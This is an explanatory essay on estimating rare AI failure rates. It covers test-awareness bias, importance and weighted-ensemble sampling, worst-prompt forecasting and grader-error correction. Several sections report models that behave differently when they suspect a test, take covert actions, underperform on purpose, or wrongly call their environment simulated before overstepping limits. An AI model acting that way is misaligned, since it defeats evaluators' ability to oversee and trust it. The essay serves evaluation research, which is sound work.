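Counting only the runs in which a model doesn't mention a test can also introduce an error, because the model produces the mention during the same run in which it may fail. Suppose models A and B each fail on 100 of 1,000 tempting tasks, and awareness of being tested has no effect on either. Model A mentions a test in 200 tasks, often when it is considering something forbidden, so those 200 include 60 of its failures. Model B never mentions a test, and its failures are spread evenly across the tasks.

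| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures on all 1,000 tasks | 100 (10%) | 100 (10%) |
| Failures on the 800 tasks with no mention | 40 (5%) | 80 (10%) |

Model A now looks twice as safe as model B, though the full comparison correctly showed that they are equally safe. If model A had instead mentioned tests only in careful runs that didn't fail, its restricted rate would be 100 in 800, or 12.5%, and it would look worse than model B. The same thing can happen in a clinical trial if researchers compare only the patients who kept taking their pills, since a treatment can affect who stops.

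Features that are fixed before the run starts, such as topic or available tools, don't cause this problem. For example, an evaluator can safely limit a comparison of two models to tasks that involve a web browser. But nobody can fix in advance whether a model will suspect a test. OpenAI's two comparisons agree, which is mildly reassuring, but both could contain the same error if models recognised tests without saying so.

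### Which way the bias runs

The usual worry is that a model behaves better when it thinks someone is watching, which makes the test rate too low. But the test rate can also be too high. OpenAI's Astra card notes that when a model behaves carelessly in a test, it may be because it mistakenly believes it is only in a toy environment.

In AISI's hacking exercises, Astra may attack only when it knows that the targets are fake, since it sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies in the simulation. But AISI also reports in the card that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated before they overstepped their limits. A model that makes this mistake in real use can cause damage, so evaluators can't simply discard failures in which the model called the setting fake.

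A model can also recognize a test but misjudge what it rewards. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) points out that a model may correctly identify an alignment test but wrongly conclude that it should follow every instruction, including dangerous ones.

That work followed the older model o3 through part of its training, during which mentions of alignment testing on alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6%. Behavior did not reliably improve as such reasoning increased. In one test, where a model could give a safety board false copies of its survey answers, reasoning about oversight increased, but the rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it began. In another, which gave the model a reason to underperform on purpose, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% between a late training checkpoint and release, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

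### Experiments that change awareness

Researchers can measure the effect directly by changing how aware a model is of being tested and counting failures again. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) inserted or removed sentences such as "This might be an alignment test" in models' reasoning, and found that this changed how often the models took covert actions. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research describes an experiment in which suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal features linked to fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests less and misbehave more.

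Abdelnabi and Salem got mixed results from *steering*, which strengthens or weakens a chosen pattern inside a model. They gave three models 150 harmful tasks, such as forging an academic transcript with a document tool. Each task had one version that named a real university and another that named an obviously made-up one, such as "Test University". The table shows how often the models carried out the task.

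| Model | Real name, unmodified | Real name, less awareness | Real name, more awareness | Made-up name, unmodified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 36.2% | 28.8% | 56.3% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.1% | 41.8% | 22.2% | 37.5% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | 12.0% | 9.3% | 27.5% | 20.8% |

Steering QwQ and Distill-Qwen towards more test awareness increased their harmful compliance, perhaps because they assumed the task had no consequences. Reducing test awareness in Qwen3 doubled its harmful compliance, which fits the concern that models behave better in tests. But Qwen3's rate also rose slightly when its awareness was increased, so steering did not simply strengthen or weaken one belief.

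Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, give a reason to distrust such experiments. They identified the 5,000 neurons whose activity differed most when a model's reasoning mentioned a test, and held them at their usual values. The share of runs mentioning a test fell from 12.6–51.8%, depending on the model and benchmark, to at most 1.4%. QwQ also refused fewer harmful requests, even in runs where it had not mentioned a test. Losing the mentions explained only 4 to 10% of the drop in refusals. About half of the drop came from the neurons' direct contribution to refusal, so the intervention partly weakened refusal itself.

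Suppressing test awareness in QwQ lowered harmful compliance in Abdelnabi and Salem's study but raised it in Feng and colleagues' study, which used different prompts and a different intervention.

The kind of test a model suspects may explain some of the disagreement. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* (2026), Qwen3-32B complied with harmful requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning showed that it suspected a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it suspected a test of its boundaries. A single awareness rate, such as Astra's 9.6%, combines both kinds of suspicion.

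The columns for the unmodified models in Abdelnabi and Salem's table are closer to what an evaluator needs. The made-up university name multiplied the failure rate by 1.7 to 1.9 in all three models. Some of that increase may be due to lower stakes, since a forged transcript from a university that doesn't exist is less harmful than one from Stanford.

An evaluator could use the same design with cues that don't alter the harm, such as placeholder file names or an implausibly tidy inbox. Randomly assigning each case to a version with or without the cue makes the two groups alike on average in everything else, including how tempting the tasks are. The difference between the groups then estimates how much the cue raises or lowers the failure rate. Cues the evaluator hasn't noticed remain in both versions and may still bias both rates.

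## Estimating outputs too rare to appear in ordinary samples

Most tests run each prompt once or a few times, which is too few to catch a failure that occurs once in 10,000 tries. Language models normally choose each *token* (a word or piece of a word) at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can get thousands of safe answers and then a harmful one.

A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 in deployment could come from rare prompts or from rare outputs. At one extreme, 1 prompt in 10,000 always leads to a failure and the others never do. At the other, every prompt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure. A random sample with one answer per prompt can't distinguish these cases, but running each prompt many times can. A developer could block a few bad prompts or train the model on them, but if every prompt can fail, a user who wants a harmful answer can get one by asking enough times.

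### The same requests asked 10,000 times

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* measured how often this happens in five models with public weights. It used 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, without any jailbreaks. For each request, it first collected one *greedy* answer, in which the model always picks its most probable next token, and then 10,000 randomly sampled answers. A judge model graded all of them.

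| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Greedy decoding misses most of these failures, because a model that refuses a request 99% of the time will usually refuse when it always picks the most probable next token. Small samples can also produce the wrong ranking of models. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but with 1,000 samples per request, it gave harmful answers to more.

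The 74% is the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer. A request counts once whether 1 or 9,000 of its answers were harmful, so Llama-3.1-8B's failure rate per answer could in principle be as low as 0.0074%.

The judge's mistakes could also inflate these figures. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 safe answers, 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful answer even if the model never gave one. But only 17.9% of Olmo's requests had any flagged answer, so the judge can't have wrongly flagged more than about 2 in 100,000 of Olmo's safe answers, assuming it errs equally often on every request. Unless it wrongly flags Llama's safe answers more often, most of the 74% of requests where Llama had a flagged answer did have a harmful one.

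Brute-force sampling is imprecise as well as expensive. If 10 of 10,000 answers to a request are harmful, the 95% interval for its failure rate runs from 0.05% to 0.18%. If none are harmful, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 3 in 10,000.

### Sampling from a less safe variant

*Importance sampling* makes up for the shortage of failures by drawing answers from a variant of the original model with weaker safeguards, which gives harmful answers much more often. Evaluators then weight each answer by the probability that the original model would write it, divided by the probability that the variant would. This is the same principle as weighting a sampled conversation by one over its sampling probability, but applied to outputs instead of prompts.

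For a fixed prompt, let $P(o)$ be the original model's probability of writing the answer $o$, and $Q(o)$ the variant's. Draw $n$ answers from the variant, and let $y_i$ be 1 if answer $o_i$ is a failure and 0 if it is not. The estimated failure rate of the original model is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(o_i)}{Q(o_i)}\,y_i.$$

As with sampled conversations, the estimate is unbiased only if $Q(o)$ is above zero for every harmful answer the original could write.

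Suppose the true failure rate on a prompt is 1 in 10,000, and the evaluator wants a relative standard error of 10%. Ordinary sampling would need about a million answers, which would contain about 100 failures. If the variant fails 20% of the time and all its failures have the same weight, that weight is $0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005$. A sample of 400 answers would contain about 80 failures, giving an estimate of $80 \times 0.0005/400 = 0.0001$. The relative standard error is again 10%, with 2,500 times fewer answers.

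To calculate a weight, the evaluator multiplies the probabilities that each model assigned to every token in the answer. Developers can read these probabilities for their own models, but outsiders testing a commercial model usually can't.

### Failures that the variant rarely produces

The weights of real failures are never equal. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the error of the estimate into two parts. Let $r$ be the variant's failure rate and $c$ the standard deviation of its failures' weights divided by their mean. Then

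$$\left(\frac{\text{standard error}}{p}\right)^2=\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{1-r}{r}+\frac{c^2}{r}\right],$$

where $p$ is the original model's true failure rate. The first term shrinks as the variant fails more often. The second is zero when all the weights are equal, and it can become enormous when the variant and the original tend to fail in different ways.

Suppose half of the original model's failures on a prompt are plain instructions and half are instructions hidden in a story. Little pushes the variant toward the story version, so it gives plain instructions in 19.99% of its answers and the story version in 0.01%. Each kind makes up 0.005% of the original model's answers, so a plain failure has a weight of 0.00025 and a story failure has a weight of 0.5.

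A sample of 400 answers from the variant has a 96% chance of containing no story failures. The evaluator would then estimate a failure rate of 0.005%, half the true rate. In most of the other cases, the sample would contain one story failure and the estimate would be about 0.13%, which is 13 times too high. The average over many samples is correct, but getting the relative error down to 10% would take about 250,000 answers, so using the variant would reduce the number of answers needed, compared with ordinary sampling, by a factor of 4 instead of 2,500. If the variant never wrote the story version, the estimate would be half the true rate no matter how many answers the evaluator drew.

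A high effective sample size can also be misleading here. It reaches its maximum in the samples without a story failure, because all the failures in them have equal weights. Yang and colleagues warn that effective sample size is least reliable when the variant covers the original's failures worst.

Long answers make this problem worse because an answer's weight is the product of the probability ratios of all its tokens. If each token is 5% more likely under the original model than under the variant, the weight is about 130 after 100 tokens and 39 billion after 500. An agent working on a coding task can write tens of thousands of tokens.

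Evaluators can limit the error in their estimates by keeping the variant close to the original model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* blends the two models' token probabilities and lets the original model finish answers that the variant began. The researchers chose the settings using a tenth of the benchmark's requests, looking for a variant whose failures resembled the original's. A more extreme variant gives harmful answers more often, but the estimates can become less accurate because its outputs differ more from the original's. Blending also gives every failure some chance of appearing, which in principle removes the bias, but any one sample may still miss a rare kind of failure.

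An evaluator could also use a less safe variant without importance weights, by blending it with the original in several proportions, measuring how often each blend fails, and extending the trend to the original alone. If blends that are 70%, 80% and 90% original fail at rates of 10%, 1% and 0.1%, the forecast for the original is 0.01%. This method assumes that the trend continues. It also has the same weakness as importance sampling, because adding more of the variant won't reveal the original's most common failure if the variant rarely produces it.

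### How much sampling the methods save

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025), from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, is early work on this problem for language models. It studied how often a random prompt would make a model output a particular token. The models always gave their most probable next token, so the output depended only on the prompt. The true rates were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Wu and Hilton measured them with about 4.3 billion random prompts per model and prompt distribution, then allowed each estimation method 65,536 runs of the model.

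Two versions of importance sampling, which searched for prompts likely to produce the chosen token, did best. *Activation extrapolation* came second. It fits a distribution to the model's internal activity on ordinary prompts and estimates how far the tail extends. Ordinary sampling did worst because it would almost never have produced the token.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation extrapolation because it doesn't depend on finding an input that causes a failure. In their example, a model computes a cryptographic hash, which scrambles its input. Finding an input that gives a particular hash is practically impossible, but the chance of that hash is easy to estimate if you treat the output as random.

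Their importance sampling also needed the exact probability of every prompt, which they could calculate because they drew each token independently. Nobody knows the exact probability that a ChatGPT user will send a particular message. Sampling over outputs avoids this problem because the model computes the probability of each output.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports that importance sampling matched brute-force estimates for harmful answers with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and made-up facts, and its advantage was largest where failures were rarest. The paper's example is estimating rates of about 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples.

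In that example, agreement with the brute-force comparison shows at most that the estimate has roughly the right order of magnitude. The comparison used 10,000 answers per request, which at a rate of 1 in 10,000 would contain one failure on average and none 37% of the time. The savings are far below the 2,500-fold ideal in the worked example. A twentyfold saving in the worked example would mean that the standard deviation of the weights was about ten times their mean.

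Yang and colleagues tested much rarer events whose true rates they could calculate. Most of these events were the appearance of a chosen token anywhere in a text of up to 50 tokens. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token at every step, so the researchers could add up the chances of the chosen token's first appearance without seeing it appear. They trained a variant of the model to produce the event often, with a penalty for departing from the original. For rates between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, this method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even when training the variant was counted.

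The estimates were still rough. On GPT-2 Small, an old model, 128 samples were enough to put 95% of estimates within a factor of about 16 of the true rate, on average, for events rarer than 1 in 10 million. That may be good enough to decide whether a failure deserves attention, given that ordinary sampling would need about 100 billion runs to measure a one-in-a-billion rate to within 10%. But it would be very hard to check whether estimates for harmful answers were equally good, because a harmful answer has no simple formula like the one for a chosen token.

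### Splitting promising answers

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, generate every token with the original model instead of the less safe variant. Their method, which comes from physical simulation, pauses generation at intervals to allocate more of the sampling budget to answers that seem to be heading toward a failure.

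Suppose an evaluator starts 100 answers, each with a weight of 0.01, and pauses after 20 tokens. Two answers have begun to comply with a harmful request and 98 have begun to refuse. The method sorts them into two groups and resamples each group to 50 answers. It copies the two compliant openings until there are 50 and divides their total weight of 0.02 equally, so each copy has a weight of 0.0004. It keeps 50 of the refusals and divides the group's total weight of 0.98 equally, so each has a weight of 0.0196. The model then continues all 100 answers, choosing new random tokens for each. If 10 of the 50 compliant openings end in a failure and no refusal does, the estimated failure rate is $10 \times 0.0004 = 0.4\%$. An ordinary sample of 100 would probably have contained no failures.

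The estimate is unbiased however the evaluator groups the answers, because each group keeps its total weight, but bad groups make it noisier. In a test where a small model wrote 1.24 toxic stories per 100,000, random groups made the method about one-fifth as efficient as ordinary sampling. Grouping by a toxicity score throughout was also worse than ordinary sampling, perhaps because the opening words of a story seldom show how it will end. The best version, which grouped early text by the model's internal activity and switched to the toxicity score later, was 2.2 times as efficient as ordinary sampling.

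A twofold gain is modest, but the method also produced fewer useless estimates of zero. With 14,336 samples, the best version estimated zero in 3% of runs, whereas ordinary sampling would do so in 84%. Importance sampling did surprisingly badly in this test. Its estimates had a standard deviation of 3.7 per 100,000 across runs, compared with 2.9 for ordinary sampling with the same number of answers.

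Liu and colleagues also report how far each method's average estimate was from the true rate, but these figures are less informative. They estimated the true rate from about a million ordinary samples, which contained only 13 failures (1.24 per 100,000). That reference rate is therefore uncertain by about 28%, so an error of 1% against it is not meaningfully better than an error of 10%.

For harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B in the three categories below, the best version came closer to the brute-force rate than importance sampling did. The last two columns show relative errors.

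| Category | Brute-force failure rate | Importance sampling | Weighted ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.6% | 31% | 14% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.8% | 44% | 16% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 129% | 26% |

These failures are too common to be a good test of rare-event methods. The researchers used 1,024 answers per run and averaged five runs. At a failure rate of 2.6%, ordinary sampling with the same total number of answers would typically be off by about 9% of that rate, so neither method had an obvious advantage over it.

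Weighted ensemble sampling has a clearer advantage when a developer changes its definition of a failure. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after collecting their samples, which raised the true rate from 4.4 to 28.9 per 100,000. When they reused the old samples, importance sampling underestimated the new rate by 58%, because the model variant it sampled from was specialized for stories that met the old definition. The weighted ensemble versions that used internal activity estimated the new rate to within about 2%.

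Other methods break a small probability into stages. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) defines a series of increasingly severe events and multiplies the chances of reaching each one from the one before. A rate of 1 in 10,000, for example, could be the product of four 10% chances, each easy to measure.

The reported savings are not a ranking, because the studies differ in what they measured and how rare it was.

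| Source | Random part | Event | Rates | Saving over ordinary sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | Prompt | One chosen token | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion | Lower error with the same budget |
| *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* | Output | Harmful or misaligned answer | Down to about 1 in 10,000 | 10 to 20 times |
| Yang and colleagues | Output | Chosen token in a short text | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a billion | Over 800 times |
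| Liu and colleagues | Output | Toxic story | About 1 in 80,000 | About 2 times |

The potential saving grows as failures become rarer. With equal weights and a variant that fails 20% of the time, importance sampling would reduce the number of samples needed by a factor of 2,500 at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, and by a factor of 25 million at 1 in 100 million. The 800-fold saving at the lower rate is therefore a smaller fraction of the ideal than the 20-fold saving at the higher rate.

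### How to score estimates of tiny rates

The choice of error measure can also change which method looks best. With squared error, overestimating a one-in-a-billion rate tenfold matters less than missing a 1 in 100,000 rate by 10%, because the absolute error is smaller. Wu and Hilton therefore used a score that depends only on the ratio between the true rate $p$ and the estimate $\hat p$:

$$\frac{p}{\hat p}-\ln\frac{p}{\hat p}-1.$$

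An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7 and one ten times too high scores 1.4, where lower is better. This suits safety work, since underestimating the rate of a dangerous failure is usually the worse mistake. But an estimate of zero, which is common for rare failures, gets an infinite score. Wu and Hilton dealt with this by adjusting each method's estimates to fit the known true rates, which an evaluator would not have in practice.

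Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a score that stays finite at zero and lets the evaluator choose how heavily to penalize underestimates. They compared Wu and Hilton's activation extrapolation with their own new method, which breaks the probability into stages. The new method was less biased and scored better on two of three small models when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. Activation extrapolation tends to overestimate, so it could score better when underestimates are penalized much more heavily. A developer deciding whether a catastrophic failure is rare enough to accept might reasonably prefer a method that tends to overestimate.

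### Forecasting the worst prompt

So far the prompt has been fixed, but a deployed model will receive some prompts that are more dangerous than any in the test. Anthropic developed a way to forecast how dangerous the worst one will be.

The method starts from each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a random answer to it shows the behavior. Let $M_n$ be the elicitation probability that only 1 prompt in $n$ exceeds, which is roughly the highest value to expect among $n$ prompts. With 1,000 test prompts, an evaluator can measure $M_{100}$ and roughly estimate $M_{1000}$, but must extrapolate to $M_{100{,}000}$.

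To do so, Anthropic converts each elicitation probability $p$ to a score $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$. *Extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, shows that the maximum of many independent draws tends toward one of three families of distributions under fairly general conditions. Anthropic assumes that the scores follow the *Gumbel* family. The share of prompts with a score above $\psi$ then falls exponentially at the high end:

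$$S(\psi) = 1-\exp\!\left(-e^{-(\psi-\mu)/\beta}\right)\approx e^{-(\psi-\mu)/\beta},$$

where $\mu$ and $\beta$ are constants and the last step uses $1-e^{-\varepsilon}\approx\varepsilon$ for small $\varepsilon$. By definition, a share $1/n$ of prompts lies above $M_n$. Setting $S(\psi_n)=1/n$ and taking logarithms gives the corresponding score, and reversing the conversion gives a power law:

$$\psi_n=\mu+\beta\ln n \;\Rightarrow\; -\ln M_n = e^{-\psi_n}=e^{-\mu}\,n^{-\beta}.$$

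Anthropic fits a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it. The company chose the Gumbel family partly by analogy with the way models' errors shrink during training, so the main argument for the method is how well it predicts.

Suppose the most dangerous 1 in 100 test prompts have an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and the most dangerous 1 in 1,000 have at least $10^{-4}$. A tenfold increase in $n$ has shrunk the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. Under the power law, each further tenfold increase shrinks it to two-thirds of its previous value. The forecast elicitation probability is $10^{-2.67}$, or 0.2%, for the worst of 10,000 prompts and $10^{-1.78}$, or 1.7%, for the worst of 100,000. An evaluator who sampled each of the 1,000 test prompts once would probably have seen no failures.

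To check the method, Anthropic had a language model write 100,000 prompts asking for dangerous information about each of 19 chemical and biological topics. Anthropic then fitted the line on 100 to 1,000 prompts and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true maximum 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when it used 900 prompts to predict the maximum among 90,000. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of only the top ten.

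The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, so the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Some of these errors matter little in practice, because the true maximum was sometimes far below one in a trillion. The values were this small because Anthropic mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which can be computed in a single run of the model, and a model could give the same information in many other words.

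In a smaller test with real answers, Anthropic sampled 100 or 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts and counted those containing a keyword for the dangerous information. Forecasts for the worst prompt were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. They were also right 75% of the time about whether at least one prompt would produce the information in more than half of its answers.

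*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* used importance sampling to estimate elicitation probabilities for real harmful answers. Anthropic had considered that estimating these by repeated sampling would take too much compute in most of its tests. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of test prompts with an elicitation probability of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new prompts exceeds $\tau$ is $1-F(\tau)^n$. The forecasts matched the results on held-out prompts well. But the 7,725 prompts were rewordings of 309 requests and were split at random, so most of the held-out prompts were rewordings of requests already in the test. Forecasts for new requests would probably be worse. The formula also can't forecast a value above the highest one in the test, which is why Anthropic needed the power law.

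### From the worst prompt to the average rate

Two models can have the same worst-prompt forecast but very different failure rates in deployment. Suppose each model receives 100,000 prompts and fails half the time on its worst one, so the worst-prompt forecast is 50% for both. If the first model never fails on any other prompt, its average failure rate is 5 in a million. If the second fails 0.1% of the time on every other prompt, its average rate is about 1 in 1,000, or about 200 times higher.

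Anthropic also forecasts the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of $n$ prompts once. This *aggregate risk* is closer to a deployment rate because, when it is small, it is about $n$ times the average failure rate. It can be high even if no single prompt is very dangerous. With 1,000 test prompts, the aggregate forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20.

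These forecasts apply only to prompts like the ones in the test. Anthropic assumed that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution and did not study what happens when they don't. Its prompts came from a language model told to extract dangerous information, so the results describe attacks of that kind. An evaluator who wanted a forecast for ordinary users would have to test a random sample of real prompts or weight the test prompts to match real use.

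Importance sampling has the same requirement, because it estimates the failure rate on one prompt at a time. The StrongREJECT requests are all harmful, and the researchers chose test prompts that were likely to cause failures so they could check their estimates by brute force. They suggest estimating failure rates on a realistic mix of safe prompts as a next step. Wording also affects the failure rate. With 100 samples per prompt, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of 100 StrongREJECT requests in their original wording, and to 61% in the most dangerous of 25 rewordings.

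Better estimates for each prompt also can't make up for too few prompts. Let $p_x$ be the elicitation probability of prompt $x$. If an evaluator draws $m$ random prompts from real use and $k$ ordinary answers to each, the variance of the estimated deployment rate is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_x)}{m}+\frac{E[p_x(1-p_x)]}{mk}.$$

Sampling more answers per prompt or using importance sampling can shrink only the second term. The first term depends on how much the prompts differ and how many of them the evaluator tests.

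Suppose 1 in 1,000 real prompts has a 10% chance of causing a failure and the rest never do, so the deployment rate is 1 in 10,000. Estimating that rate with a relative standard error of 10% takes about a million prompts with one answer per prompt. If the evaluator knew every tested prompt's exact elicitation probability, it would take about 100,000. If instead 1 in 10,000 prompts always caused a failure and the rest never did, the evaluator would need about a million prompts even with the exact probabilities.

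## Correcting for grader errors when failures are rare

When a model fails in only 1 of 10,000 uses, even an automated grader that rarely makes mistakes can produce far more false flags than there are failures.

### A good grader at 1 in 10,000

Suppose a grader catches 90% of failures (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 acceptable outputs (a specificity of 99.9%). The table compares its results on an enriched set, where 20% of cases are failures, with its results on a random sample of real use.

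| | Enriched set | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Failures | 2,000 | 100 |
| Failures flagged | 1,800 | 90 |
| Acceptable outputs flagged | 8 | 1,000 |
| True rate | 20% | 0.01% |
| Apparent rate | 18.1% | 0.109% |
| Share of flags that are real failures | 99.6% | 8% |

The grader looks excellent on the enriched set, where nearly every flag is right and the apparent failure rate is only a tenth below the true rate. In real use, the apparent rate is 11 times the true rate, and 11 of every 12 flags are false. The grader's error rates are the same in both columns, but real use has 10,000 acceptable outputs for every failure, while the enriched set has four.

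The last row is the *positive predictive value*, which follows from Bayes' rule. Let $p$ be the true failure rate, $\mathrm{Se}$ the sensitivity and $\phi$ the *false-flag rate*, which is 1 minus the specificity. Then

$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{\mathrm{Se}\,p}{\mathrm{Se}\,p+\phi(1-p)}.$$

When failures are rare, the number of false flags hardly depends on how safe the model is. So if a developer halved the true failure rate in the example, the apparent rate would fall by only 4%.

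Missed failures matter much less than false flags. A sensitivity of 90% can lower the apparent rate by at most a tenth, but false flags can inflate it by an arbitrarily large factor as failures become rarer. Dobi and colleagues report that Pinterest therefore writes its labeling prompts to minimize false flags while keeping sensitivity above a set level. Pinterest normally publishes the apparent rate to its dashboards, and starts correcting it when the estimated false-flag rate reaches about a tenth of the apparent rate, compared with 92% in the example.

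Weighting also magnifies false flags. In the earlier example with two risk strata, each low-risk conversation in the sample represented 1,980 real ones. This grader would wrongly flag about five of the 5,000 low-risk conversations, which would add about 9,900 false failures to the estimate, when the true total is about 4,000.

### Solving for the true rate

If the developer knows the grader's error rates, it can work backward from the apparent rate $a$. Flags come from failures that the grader catches and acceptable outputs that it wrongly flags, so

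$$a=\mathrm{Se}\,p+\phi(1-p)=\phi+(\mathrm{Se}-\phi)\,p \;\Rightarrow\; p=\frac{a-\phi}{\mathrm{Se}-\phi}.$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978. In the example, the correction gives $(0.00109-0.001)/(0.9-0.001)$, or 0.0001, which is the true rate. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark of authoritarian tendencies in language models, applies the same formula under the name *adjusted count*.

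The corrected failure rate is sensitive to error in the developer's estimate of $\phi$, because the numerator subtracts two nearly equal numbers. Suppose reviewers confirm 2,000 outputs as acceptable and the grader flags two of them. The estimate of $\phi$, 0.1%, is exactly right, but its 95% interval runs from 0.012% to 0.36%. Using the low end gives a corrected failure rate about 11 times the true rate, and using the high end gives a negative rate, which the developer would report as zero.

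A new sample of 2,000 acceptable outputs would usually give a different result. The table shows the possible results, assuming the developer knows the sensitivity and the apparent rate exactly.

| False flags among 2,000 acceptable outputs | Probability | Corrected rate, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 12.1 |
| 1 | 27% | 6.6 |
| 2 | 27% | 1.0 |
| 3 or more | 32% | Below zero |

With the same uncertainty about $\phi$, the corrected rate on the enriched set would only range from 19.8% to 20.1%, so a developer who tested the correction on that set would not see the problem.

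### How many acceptable outputs people must check

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate as approximately

$$\frac{1}{(\mathrm{Se}-\phi)^2}\left[\frac{a(1-a)}{n}+\frac{(1-p)^2\phi(1-\phi)}{m_0}+\frac{p^2\,\mathrm{Se}(1-\mathrm{Se})}{m_1}\right],$$

where $n$ is the number of cases that only the grader labels, $m_0$ the number of adjudicated negatives (outputs that reviewers confirmed as acceptable) and $m_1$ the number of adjudicated failures. The developer can shrink the first term cheaply by grading tens of millions of cases. A hundred adjudicated failures reduce the third term's contribution to about 3% of the true rate. The second term is the expensive one.

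With 2,000 adjudicated negatives, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about eight times the true rate. This is hardly better than the uncorrected rate, which is too high by about ten times the true rate. With fewer than about 1,300, correcting would typically make the estimate worse. The veterinary epidemiologist Matthias Greiner showed in 2003 that the correction can increase the average error, as Fiedler (2026) notes in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*.

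The developer needs about 500,000 adjudicated negatives to bring the standard error down to half the true rate, 2 million to bring it down to a quarter, and 12 million to bring it down to a tenth. These numbers are about 12 times what the developer would need if people reviewed random outputs and counted the failures without a grader.

Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when the correction beats human review with the same number of labels. Under this condition, a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity would need 99.99% on both at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. They tested seven language-model judges on Chatbot Arena comparisons between an older model, Alpaca-13B, and other models. None met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark, AlpacaEval.

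They also propose a rule for splitting a labeling budget between negatives and failures. In the example, the rule gives about 92 negatives per failure. But it uses the apparent rate in place of the true one, which is harmless when outcomes are common but here makes the ratio too low by a factor of 11. With the true rate, the best split is about 1,000 negatives per failure.

Limiting the error rates to plausible values helps a little. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, and confines the error rates to 75% intervals from the human labels. This cut the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or 30% when cases were also divided by the judge's confidence. For two false flags in 2,000, the interval for the false-flag rate would be about 0.06% to 0.25%, which still allows any failure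 rate from zero to about five times the true rate.

Some developers only need to show that the failure rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts the limit on true failures into a limit on flags, then lowers it to allow for uncertainty about the grader's error rates. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, the example grader should flag at most 0.19% of outputs. With 2,000 adjudicated negatives, the allowance lowers that to 0.07%, so a model with 0.109% of its outputs flagged would fail the test even though its true failure rate is a tenth of the limit. The model would need about 4,100 negatives to have an even chance of passing. By the rule of three, 3,000 random outputs with no failures would show the same thing without a grader.

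Reducing false flags is usually more practical than measuring them precisely. Suppose a second, slower grader rechecks every flagged output, keeps 90% of the real failures and rejects 99% of the false flags. The combined sensitivity falls to 81%, but the false-flag rate falls to 1 in 100,000. Of the remaining flags, 89% are real failures, and about 24,000 adjudicated negatives give the precision that previously took 2 million. These gains depend on the second grader not sharing the first one's mistakes. Dobi and colleagues find that false flags are typically borderline cases, which could easily fool both graders.

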